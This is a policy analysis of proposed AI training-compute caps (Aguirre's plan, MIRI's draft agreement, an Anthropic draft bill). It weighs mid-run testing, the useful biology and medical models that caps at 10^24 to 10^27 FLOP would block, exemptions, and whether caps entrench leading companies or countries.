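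The best reason to keep an outright cap as well is that bad tests are harder to correct for. Review could start at 10^25 FLOP, test results could determine what is allowed above that, and nobody could exceed 10^27 whatever the results. Aguirre's plan works roughly this way. His cap matters most where a wrong test result would be most dangerous, and the tests keep harmless models below it from being restricted.

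A company using 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would take 87 days to complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day and 10^26 on the 29th, so the company would have to notify the regulator before it started. The company and the regulator could then agree on which tests the model must take and which results would stop it, before either knew how the model would perform.

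The company could save a copy of the weights on day 29 and give it to the testers. An unfinished model makes a poor agent, but turning it into a passable one might take only about 10^21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the run. If training continued during three weeks of tests, the model would have reached 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP by the time the results arrived. If the company had to pause training until then, the idle chips would cost it about $50 million, based on the training costs that Erben and colleagues give. It could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers.

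Testing during the training run gives the regulator a chance to stop a dangerous model before it is finished. A final test is still needed, because most of the training that makes a model an agent comes at the end. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deployment would not stop a developer from using a model internally. A tool-only law would have to require the final test before internal use as well, or a company could use a forbidden agent for AI research without releasing it.

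A pass would also have to expire, because new scaffolds and cheaper inference can make a model more capable after its test. The regulator would need to repeat the test periodically and withdraw permission if the result changed. It can do this while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Once the developer has published them, nobody can withdraw the model, so the test before release has to be strict enough to allow for whatever people may later build around it.

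## Useful AI systems that a cap would forbid

A compute cap forbids every model above the limit, including useful ones that a test could show to be harmless. How many useful systems this rules out depends mainly on where the limit is. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped several of the leading models in biology, while no known model of any kind has reached 10^27.

### Real systems against three caps

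Developers of biology models often publish their training compute, so these models are good first examples. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, because damaging changes tend to produce sequences to which the model assigns a low probability. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues put the training compute of its largest version at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

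Two other large biology models are also just above 10^24 FLOP. ESM3 designs proteins, including a glowing protein only 58% similar to the closest one known, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Basecamp Research's EDEN helps to design gene therapies and took 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about ten times as much, though the company calls EDEN's compute comparable to "GPT-4 class models".

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a 100,000th of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, according to Aguirre's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which implies about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are well below every proposed cap. The newer AlphaFold 3 is probably below them too, because Epoch AI finds that the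 largest protein language models take about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models of AlphaFold's type, which would put the specialised ones at around 10^23 FLOP.

Weather models can also be small. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a forecasting model from 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Even at full speed, that comes to only:

32 × (2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (2.4 × 10^6 s) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

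Medical models vary more in training compute, because many start from a general language model. Google built MedGemma 27B, which answers medical questions, from Gemma 3, a general model with 27 billion weights trained on 14 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Gemma 3, before any medical training. Companies that make driving systems generally keep their training compute private.

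| System | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Caps exceeded | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | protein shapes | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^22 | none | Keep the Future Human; Asimov Press |
| GraphCast | weather | at most 2 × 10^22 | none | chips and training time |
| AlphaFold 3 | protein shapes | probably around 10^23 or less | none | inferred from Epoch AI |
| xTrimo | proteins | 6 × 10^23 | none | Brixi and colleagues |
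| ESM3 | protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues |
| EDEN | gene therapies | 1.95 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Basecamp Research |
| Evo 2 | genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues |
| MedGemma 27B | medicine | at least 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | weights and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general language | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Brixi and colleagues |
| Veo 3 | video | probably above 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 | Epoch AI |
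| GPT-4o | general language | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | general language | 5 × 10^26 | 10^24, 10^25 | Epoch AI |

A cap of 10^25 would have allowed all the scientific models in the table. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that level, of which 30 were language models and three were video generators. It also looked for models above that level in biology, audio and game-playing, and found none.

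Narrow models may not stay that small. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Evo 2 in early 2025, biology models would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year and 10^27 in under five. EDEN, announced a year after Evo 2, used slightly less compute, so growth may have slowed. But Basecamp Research (2026) plans to collect DNA from over 100 million new species and expand known genetic diversity a hundredfold. If that yielded even ten times EDEN's training data, training a model of the same size on it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

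### How much a low cap would cost biology

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented the Arc Institute from building a genome model. Its smaller version of Evo 2 has 6.5 billion weights and took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The institute could also have trained a model of about 18 billion weights on all the data it used for the largest one, which has 40 billion:

10^24 ÷ (6 × 9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 weights

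The cap would have reduced accuracy somewhat. Brixi and colleagues found that the 40-billion-weight version responded more strongly than the smaller one to deletions in two types of small RNA genes. It also better predicted how quickly cells break down messenger RNA. Biohub reports that larger versions of ESM3 could solve harder design problems.

Better methods can make up for some of what a cap would rule out. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* puts the training compute of Biohub's newer protein model, ESMC, at 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of ESM3's total. ESMC underlies ESMFold2, and Scientific American reports Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3.

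Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that progress in the field depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. It covers 1,196 models, but only a small subset have compute estimates, which range from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's cap would therefore have blocked a few of the largest biology models and made research at that scale harder, but left most of the field legal.

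### Exemptions for narrow systems

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, allows exemptions that are meant to keep the cap from blocking useful systems. The technical body that runs the agreement may grant exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe, but the United States or China could veto any exemption. One type lets a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The other gives a presumption of approval to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

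The second type matters because the draft makes even legal runs in that range difficult. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse. They may examine all the code and training data. For a medical model, that could include patients' records, so the draft requires supervised access and safeguards against copying.

Evo 2 would be one of the easier cases. An inspector could check that its training data contained only DNA, with no English text or computer code, and conclude that it could not run a company or do AI research. Its new network design, which trains up to three times as fast as older designs on very long sequences, would be a bigger obstacle. MIRI would allow only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the technical body would have to approve the design first. If the design also worked well for language,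 approving it for biology could make general AI cheaper to train.

A narrow model can also be dangerous. The 2023 US executive order on AI required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences once their training used 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Its threshold for general models was a thousand times higher. The developers of the biology model Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Their tests confirmed that the model performed poorly on human viruses, but they warn that further training could get around this precaution. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the biology models it covered. An exemption for medicine would therefore need a review of biological risks as well as a check that the model was narrow.

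It is much harder to show that a system is narrow when its task needs broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that a fairly small system can drive a car reasonably well, but that one reliable enough for the road needs extensive understanding of the world. A medical assistant has to read notes written in ordinary language, follow an argument and explain a diagnosis to a patient. A developer could honestly say that medicine required all of these abilities, and the result would still be a general language model.

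Aguirre himself expects developers to train some systems this way. He suggests that a company with a fixed compute budget might spend half on general pretraining and half on a narrow range of tasks. The system would be superhuman at those tasks and have nearly human general intelligence. Suppose a company asked for an exemption to train such a medical model with 10^25 FLOP. The general pretraining alone would use five times the compute that MIRI's cap allows. Anyone who later obtained the weights might be able to turn the model into a programming agent with about 10^21 FLOP, judging by the agent described earlier that took the least compute.

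An inspector could insist that the model learn only from medical images and measurements, but the model would then be a much less useful assistant. It might be better to require the developer to keep the weights on monitored servers and get permission for any further training. That would make the exemption safer, though universities and hospitals could no longer download the model and adapt it. About a fifth of the biology models in Epoch AI's database are adapted from an existing model.

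People also increasingly use narrow models through general ones. Basecamp Research has made EDEN's tools for designing antibiotics and vaccines available in Claude Science, an Anthropic product for researchers. The company says this can reduce several weeks of work on a pathogen to a single conversation. An exemption for EDEN alone would preserve the biology model but not the convenience that Claude adds.

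### General models used as tools

Exemptions cannot help Claude and other general models much. A model that can read the literature, write programs and plan a proof is useful because it is broadly capable, and a low cap forbids it for the same reason. If a regulator exempted a model for use in mathematics, its owner would still have the weights of a system that could do AI research.

The regulator could instead exempt a use, for example by letting a company train one large model and run it only on approved problems inside a monitored facility. This would preserve some of the benefit but give up the main advantage of a cap, which is that the dangerous model is never built.

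Two results from 2026 illustrate the kind of work a compute cap might prevent. OpenAI used thousands of agents to produce a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in a few days. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs, which previously took experts years, can rule out certain kinds of fault for every input up to a set size, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tries.

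The companies have not published the training compute behind either result. Aguirre's cap would probably not have blocked either, unless his method of counting raised the totals above 10^27. A cap of 10^25 would probably have blocked both, since leading general models had passed that level by 2023, and a cap of 10^24 almost certainly would have.

What the world would have lost also depends on when the cap started, because MIRI's agreement lets people keep older models. If it had started in August 2025, mathematicians could still have used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, given them far more compute at run time and trained them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. If it started today, people could keep the models behind the 2026 results and would lose whatever their successors might have done. A later start gives up fewer benefits but leaves more dangerous models in use.

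The software proofs look easier to reproduce with older models, because a computer can check repeated attempts with little compute. Someone still has to state correctly what "secure" means for a given program, and more attempts do not solve that problem, though a human expert could help.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case, because extra inference seems to help least on the most difficult problems. The models of August 2025 probably could not have found the proof in a few days. No one knows whether they could have helped mathematicians find it over a few years.

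### What tools can deliver

Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. He thinks society has barely begun to use the AI it already has. Many of the most capable systems are narrow and need little compute, and experts can use them without being replaced. He points out that physics already has physicists, and that medicine has researchers who would make enormous use of better tools. With less reason to build ever larger models, companies could focus on making smaller ones better and more specialised.

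He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth it because almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, whereas a disaster could be permanent. The argument is weaker for people who are already seriously ill, since a cure that arrives twenty years late will not help them.

Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who once worked at DeepMind and thinks language models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one. But Webb assumes that developers could keep making and improving new models of that size. His argument therefore supports a cap set somewhat above GPT-4. It gives much less support to MIRI's cap, which is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and comes with restrictions on the research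 that would improve the models.

Aguirre's plan depends on some of the abilities that a low cap might restrict. He wants a national effort to use AI to rewrite existing software in provably secure form, and he hopes AI will also help prove properties of other AI systems, such as that a person can always shut them down. The software proofs of 2026 are a step towards this. They came from a general model that MIRI's cap would probably have prohibited, though Aguirre's own cap would probably have allowed it.

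Critics think the loss would be much larger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to the proposed ban on superintelligence in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, says that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argues that the benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

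Castro does not discuss compute caps in the ITIF statement, and the strength of the objection depends on how low the cap is. The objection is serious for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, under which nobody could train a new model as large as the leading general ones. It is weaker for now against a limit of 10^27, because developers could still build everything that exists today. Castro also does not estimate how much medical progress would require AI beyond the tools that Aguirre would allow. Castro's other objection, that China would carry on regardless, applies to a ban in one country, but both Aguirre and MIRI want China to take part.

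Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their agreement and argue that the risk of extinction outweighs it. They do not claim that tools would supply nearly all of AI's benefits. Someone who accepts their view of the risk could agree with Castro about the benefits and still support the cap.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test part of this now by giving the 2026 problems to older models. A model trained before August 2025 cannot have memorised a proof from September 2026, so the comparison would be unusually clean if the agents had no internet access and no hints in their instructions. The Navier–Stokes run would be expensive to repeat, but the smaller run on the Euler equations would be much cheaper. Researchers could give the older models ten or a hundred times as much inference and see whether they solved the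 problems. If they did, a halt in 2025 would have held mathematics back less than it seems. A failure would be weaker evidence, because somebody might later find a better way to run the same models.

The software proofs would allow a more detailed comparison. Researchers could have older models, and new ones trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, try to verify the same 123 libraries, then record how many each model completed and at what cost. They would have to exclude the published proofs from the new models' training data.

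Aguirre's claim is about people using tools, so a fair test must include people. One group of scientists could use narrow systems and a general model below the cap, while a second group used the strongest agents available. Both would get the same problems, time and budget. If the second group finished only slightly sooner, Aguirre would be right that tools are nearly enough. If it solved problems that the first group could not, the critics would have a much stronger case.

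Developers of narrow scientific models could publish results for several model sizes trained on the same data, as the Evo 2 and ESM3 teams partly did. These results would be most useful if they showed whether larger models lead to more successful laboratory experiments, since a better score at predicting DNA may not produce a better treatment. The benefits to medicine will take the longest to judge, because a drug designed with AI today could spend years in clinical trials before anyone knows whether it works.

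## Do compute caps protect the companies already ahead?

If a compute cap stops anyone from training a new model above the limit, a company that already owns a model that large may not face an equally strong rival for years. But the cap also stops the richest developers from training ever larger models, which gives smaller developers a chance to catch up. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether the cap is above or below the compute used to train the models that exist when it starts.

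### How a cap could entrench the leaders

Compute caps protect the leading companies most directly through grandfathering, which lets people keep models made before a rule took effect. Under MIRI's agreement, the owners of models above 10^24 FLOP would keep them, while newcomers who trained from scratch would have to stay below that limit. Newcomers could catch up only through better methods, which MIRI also wants to slow. The old models would therefore stay ahead longer if the agreement worked well.

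Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below what countries already have. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but MIRI's agreement would not require anyone to scrap models. Nobody could recall weights that are already public, but the owners of closed models could delete or switch off their models.

Grandfathering could also start a race among developers before the agreement takes effect. The draft treats any AI created before then as an existing model, even if its developer has not released it, so a company that saw the agreement coming would have a strong reason to finish the largest model it could in time.

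Paperwork costs small developers proportionately more. Suppose the audits and reports for one model cost $1 million. At the prices Erben and colleagues give, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million, so the checks would add 0.14%, compared with 14% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. MIRI proposes to start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, where the computing costs roughly $10,000, and sending an American and a Chinese inspector to the site could easily cost more.

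The hardware rules in MIRI's draft would have a similar effect. They would require the owners of small clusters, but not of large data centres, to move their chips into shared facilities. Small developers would then depend more on the operators of large sites, some of whom also build AI.

Officials who grant permission may come to favour the companies they deal with most. A fixed compute cap gives them little room to do so, but the plans also require judgements that a company could try to influence. MIRI's list of approved techniques would probably include established companies' methods from the start, while a start-up with a new design would have to apply. Under Aguirre's scheme for licensing chips, the seller would grant the permissions by default, which would give Nvidia a great deal of power over its customers. He notes that the chips could instead require signatures from several parties,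 so that no single one was in control.

Aguirre's way of counting compute may also hurt companies that are behind, because one that caught up by learning from a rival's model would have to add the rival's training compute to its own total.

### How a cap could help followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leaders usually stay ahead even as AI gets cheaper. Better chips and methods allow more developers to afford to train a model of a given ability (the "access effect"), but they also allow each developer to train a better model than before (the "performance effect"). The companies with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and by the time others can afford those abilities, the leaders have more advanced ones.

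A fixed cap removes part of the performance effect, because the leader can no longer use cheaper chips or a bigger budget to train with more compute. The leader still gains from better methods, unless regulators lower the cap as methods improve.

Suppose a leader trains at a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a follower uses 10^26. Both have the same methods, which improve threefold a year. The follower can match the leader's first model after:

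log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By then the leader may have a better one. The table shows the effective compute each could use after 2.1 years, measured against the methods available at the start. The fivefold growth is Epoch AI's figure for frontier training runs.

| Rule | Leader (FLOP) | Follower (FLOP) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap; only the leader's compute grows fivefold a year | 2.9 × 10^29 | 10^27 | 290-fold |
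| No cap; both grow fivefold a year | 2.9 × 10^29 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 10-fold |
| Fixed cap; follower's compute stays the same | 10^28 | 10^27 | 10-fold |
| Fixed cap; follower's compute grows fivefold a year up to the cap | 10^28 | 10^28 | none |
| Cap falls threefold a year; follower's compute stays the same | 10^27 | 10^27 | none |

Under a fixed cap, the follower has to buy more compute to catch up, because better methods help both companies equally. It reaches the cap in 17 months if its compute grows fivefold a year, but needs almost eight years if its budget stays the same and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.35 a year. A falling cap closes the gap without extra spending by the follower, but it does so by stopping the leader from advancing.

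The assumption that both companies have the same methods favors the follower. A leader that kept its methods secret for a year would have a threefold advantage even if both trained at the cap. It could also use its extra chips to run more experiments below the cap. Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit research to 15% of a company's compute would do little to reduce this advantage, because a company with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as much research.

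Companies that are behind could also build on open-weight models, the best of which are only months behind the best closed models. Under MIRI's agreement, a newcomer could post-train an open model with up to 10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $100,000. Richer companies would face the same limit on each run. The newcomer could not match the best closed models this way, but it would start much closer to them than if it trained from scratch.

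### Caps above and below the frontier

Aguirre's cap is above the training compute of every known model, so no company already has a model that the cap would stop others from matching. Even if a company passed 10^27 FLOP before the law took effect, his risk tiers would prohibit that model. The cap would restrict the largest developers first, and anyone who could raise about $700 million could train with as much compute as they do. Without a cap, the money needed to match the leaders keeps rising.

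Most of the burden on smaller companies would come from Aguirre's other rules. Strict liability might deter start-ups that a single lawsuit could bankrupt, although the safe harbour for low compute would protect many of them. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, which may be necessary for safety but would weaken one of the main checks on the leading companies.

Aguirre thinks a tool-only world would probably have more room for start-ups than the present course. He finds it baffling that a venture capitalist would want a runaway to superintelligence, since such systems would "eat all of the startups as a snack". His argument seems right if the alternative to a cap is a runaway, but it is less helpful to a start-up choosing between a cap and a few more years of ordinary competition.

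MIRI's cap does much more to protect incumbents, because it is below the frontier and many models above it stay in use. But it also prevents the companies that own those models from training successors, and limits how much they can improve the models they have. They would keep their position in an industry whose models had largely stopped improving. That could be a heavy loss for companies whose value depends on future models.

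### The order among countries

A freeze could also preserve the order among countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without making others stop, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years. Under a worldwide halt, those gaps would close much more slowly. The draft still lists the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks, because the United States would give up the chance to extend it.

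Other countries would have less say, because only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need approval from both countries, whose companies might compete with it. The technical body would also share information about the run with both governments.

The council could admit more members, and the training limits would also apply to the two powers. Even so, countries that agree to a fixed ranking may come to resent it. The Washington Naval Treaty held Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw.

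Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or give ground to authoritarian governments. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He expects particular trouble once an international body has to approve new systems as well as stop them, because the body would struggle to evaluate them without sharing algorithms and other secrets among its members. Leading countries might refuse to share, partly because it would help those that are behind. He still thinks there is a strong case for having the option to restrain AI.

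### Sacks and the Anthropic draft

The entrenchment argument reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would class models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected the next day, writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

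Sacks raised the subject again on November 30, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated his call for federal rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that compliance would burden small developers more and give richer laboratories an advantage. It puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Public estimates suggest a smaller gap. Grok 4, the largest known run, used 50 times the threshold, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold.

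Sacks is right that smaller companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million. But the policy framework behind the draft, which Anthropic proposed in June 2026, also has a size test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language, in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). If the bill kept the size test, it would not cover a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget, however much compute its model took. Sacks's "eventually" would then apply to start-ups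 that grew large, which is a much weaker objection.

Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft would protect Anthropic from the government. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider the harm to the model's developer. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

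Both complaints are about a leading company helping to write the rules for its industry, not about a cap, since the draft would let companies train models of any size. An actual ban at 10^25 FLOP would hurt Anthropic far more than a start-up, because Anthropic could no longer train models like those it sells, while most start-ups could carry on. Sacks's objection applies better to the duties that accompany a cap, such as the reports Aguirre proposes starting at 10^25 FLOP or the inspections MIRI proposes starting at 10^22.

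Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Aguirre also starts with liability, but in a much stricter form, and he considers it insufficient for the largest risks.

### Who would control the computation

Rules that restrain companies can give governments too much power. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have a lot of control over how people use computing power. He considers this far safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, in which the government would own the most powerful software. Regulators could also measure only how much computing the chips do, without access to models or data. That would be enough to enforce a cap, but not to check whether a system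 was narrow or passive.

Scher and colleagues likewise accept that a government could abuse their agreement's controls on chips, training and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could build a superintelligence controlled by as few as one to ten people. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely soon and its makers can control it. If it is a long way off, the new powers would create a risk of government abuse for years before they prevented the larger danger.

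Aguirre's first step against concentrated power is to avoid building AGI. He doubts that open models alone would be enough, and points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems although free alternatives exist. He also proposes spreading the economic benefits of AI, for example by making AI companies pay the people whose data they use, or by having governments invest some of their tax revenue from AI in the companies' shares and pay dividends to the public.

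### Remedies

An expiry date for older models would address grandfathering. A treaty could let owners keep a closed model above the cap for, say, three years and then require them to retire it. Users would lose a useful system, and open models would remain available. The expiry date would therefore shift the advantage to whoever had released strong weights, including several Chinese companies, so American negotiators would probably resist it. To prevent a race to train large models before the cap took effect, the treaty could limit the three-year exemption to models that existed when negotiations were announced. Inspectors would then need a reliable record of which models each company had at that time.

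Another option is to let the owner of a grandfathered model keep the weights but require it to sell access on equal terms to everyone, including rivals. This would preserve the model's benefits without spreading copies. The terms would need care, because owners sometimes restrict use for the same reasons that motivate a halt. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI. Such a limit holds back competitors, but it may also slow the kind of research that MIRI wants to stop.

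Aguirre favours development by public and nonprofit institutions whose charters commit them to the public interest. He mentions Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, as a model, and the US National AI Research Resource as a start on public computing. Public money would pay for many more runs under a low cap. At the prices used above, $700 million would fund one run at Aguirre's limit or about 1,000 at MIRI's. MIRI's shared facilities could also reserve some of their chips for universities and small companies, since inspectors would already be there.

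Thresholds based on a company's size are the most practical way to spare start-ups the paperwork. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests a trigger based on yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. Unlike a revenue test, this would cover laboratories with nothing to sell. The law would also have to combine the spending of related companies, or a large company could split up to stay under the threshold.

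Exempting small companies makes sense for reporting but not for the cap. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, an exemption would help almost nobody, because a company that can spend $700 million on one training run is not small. A run at 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, so an exemption from a cap at that level would let thousands of companies train the models that MIRI wants to prevent.
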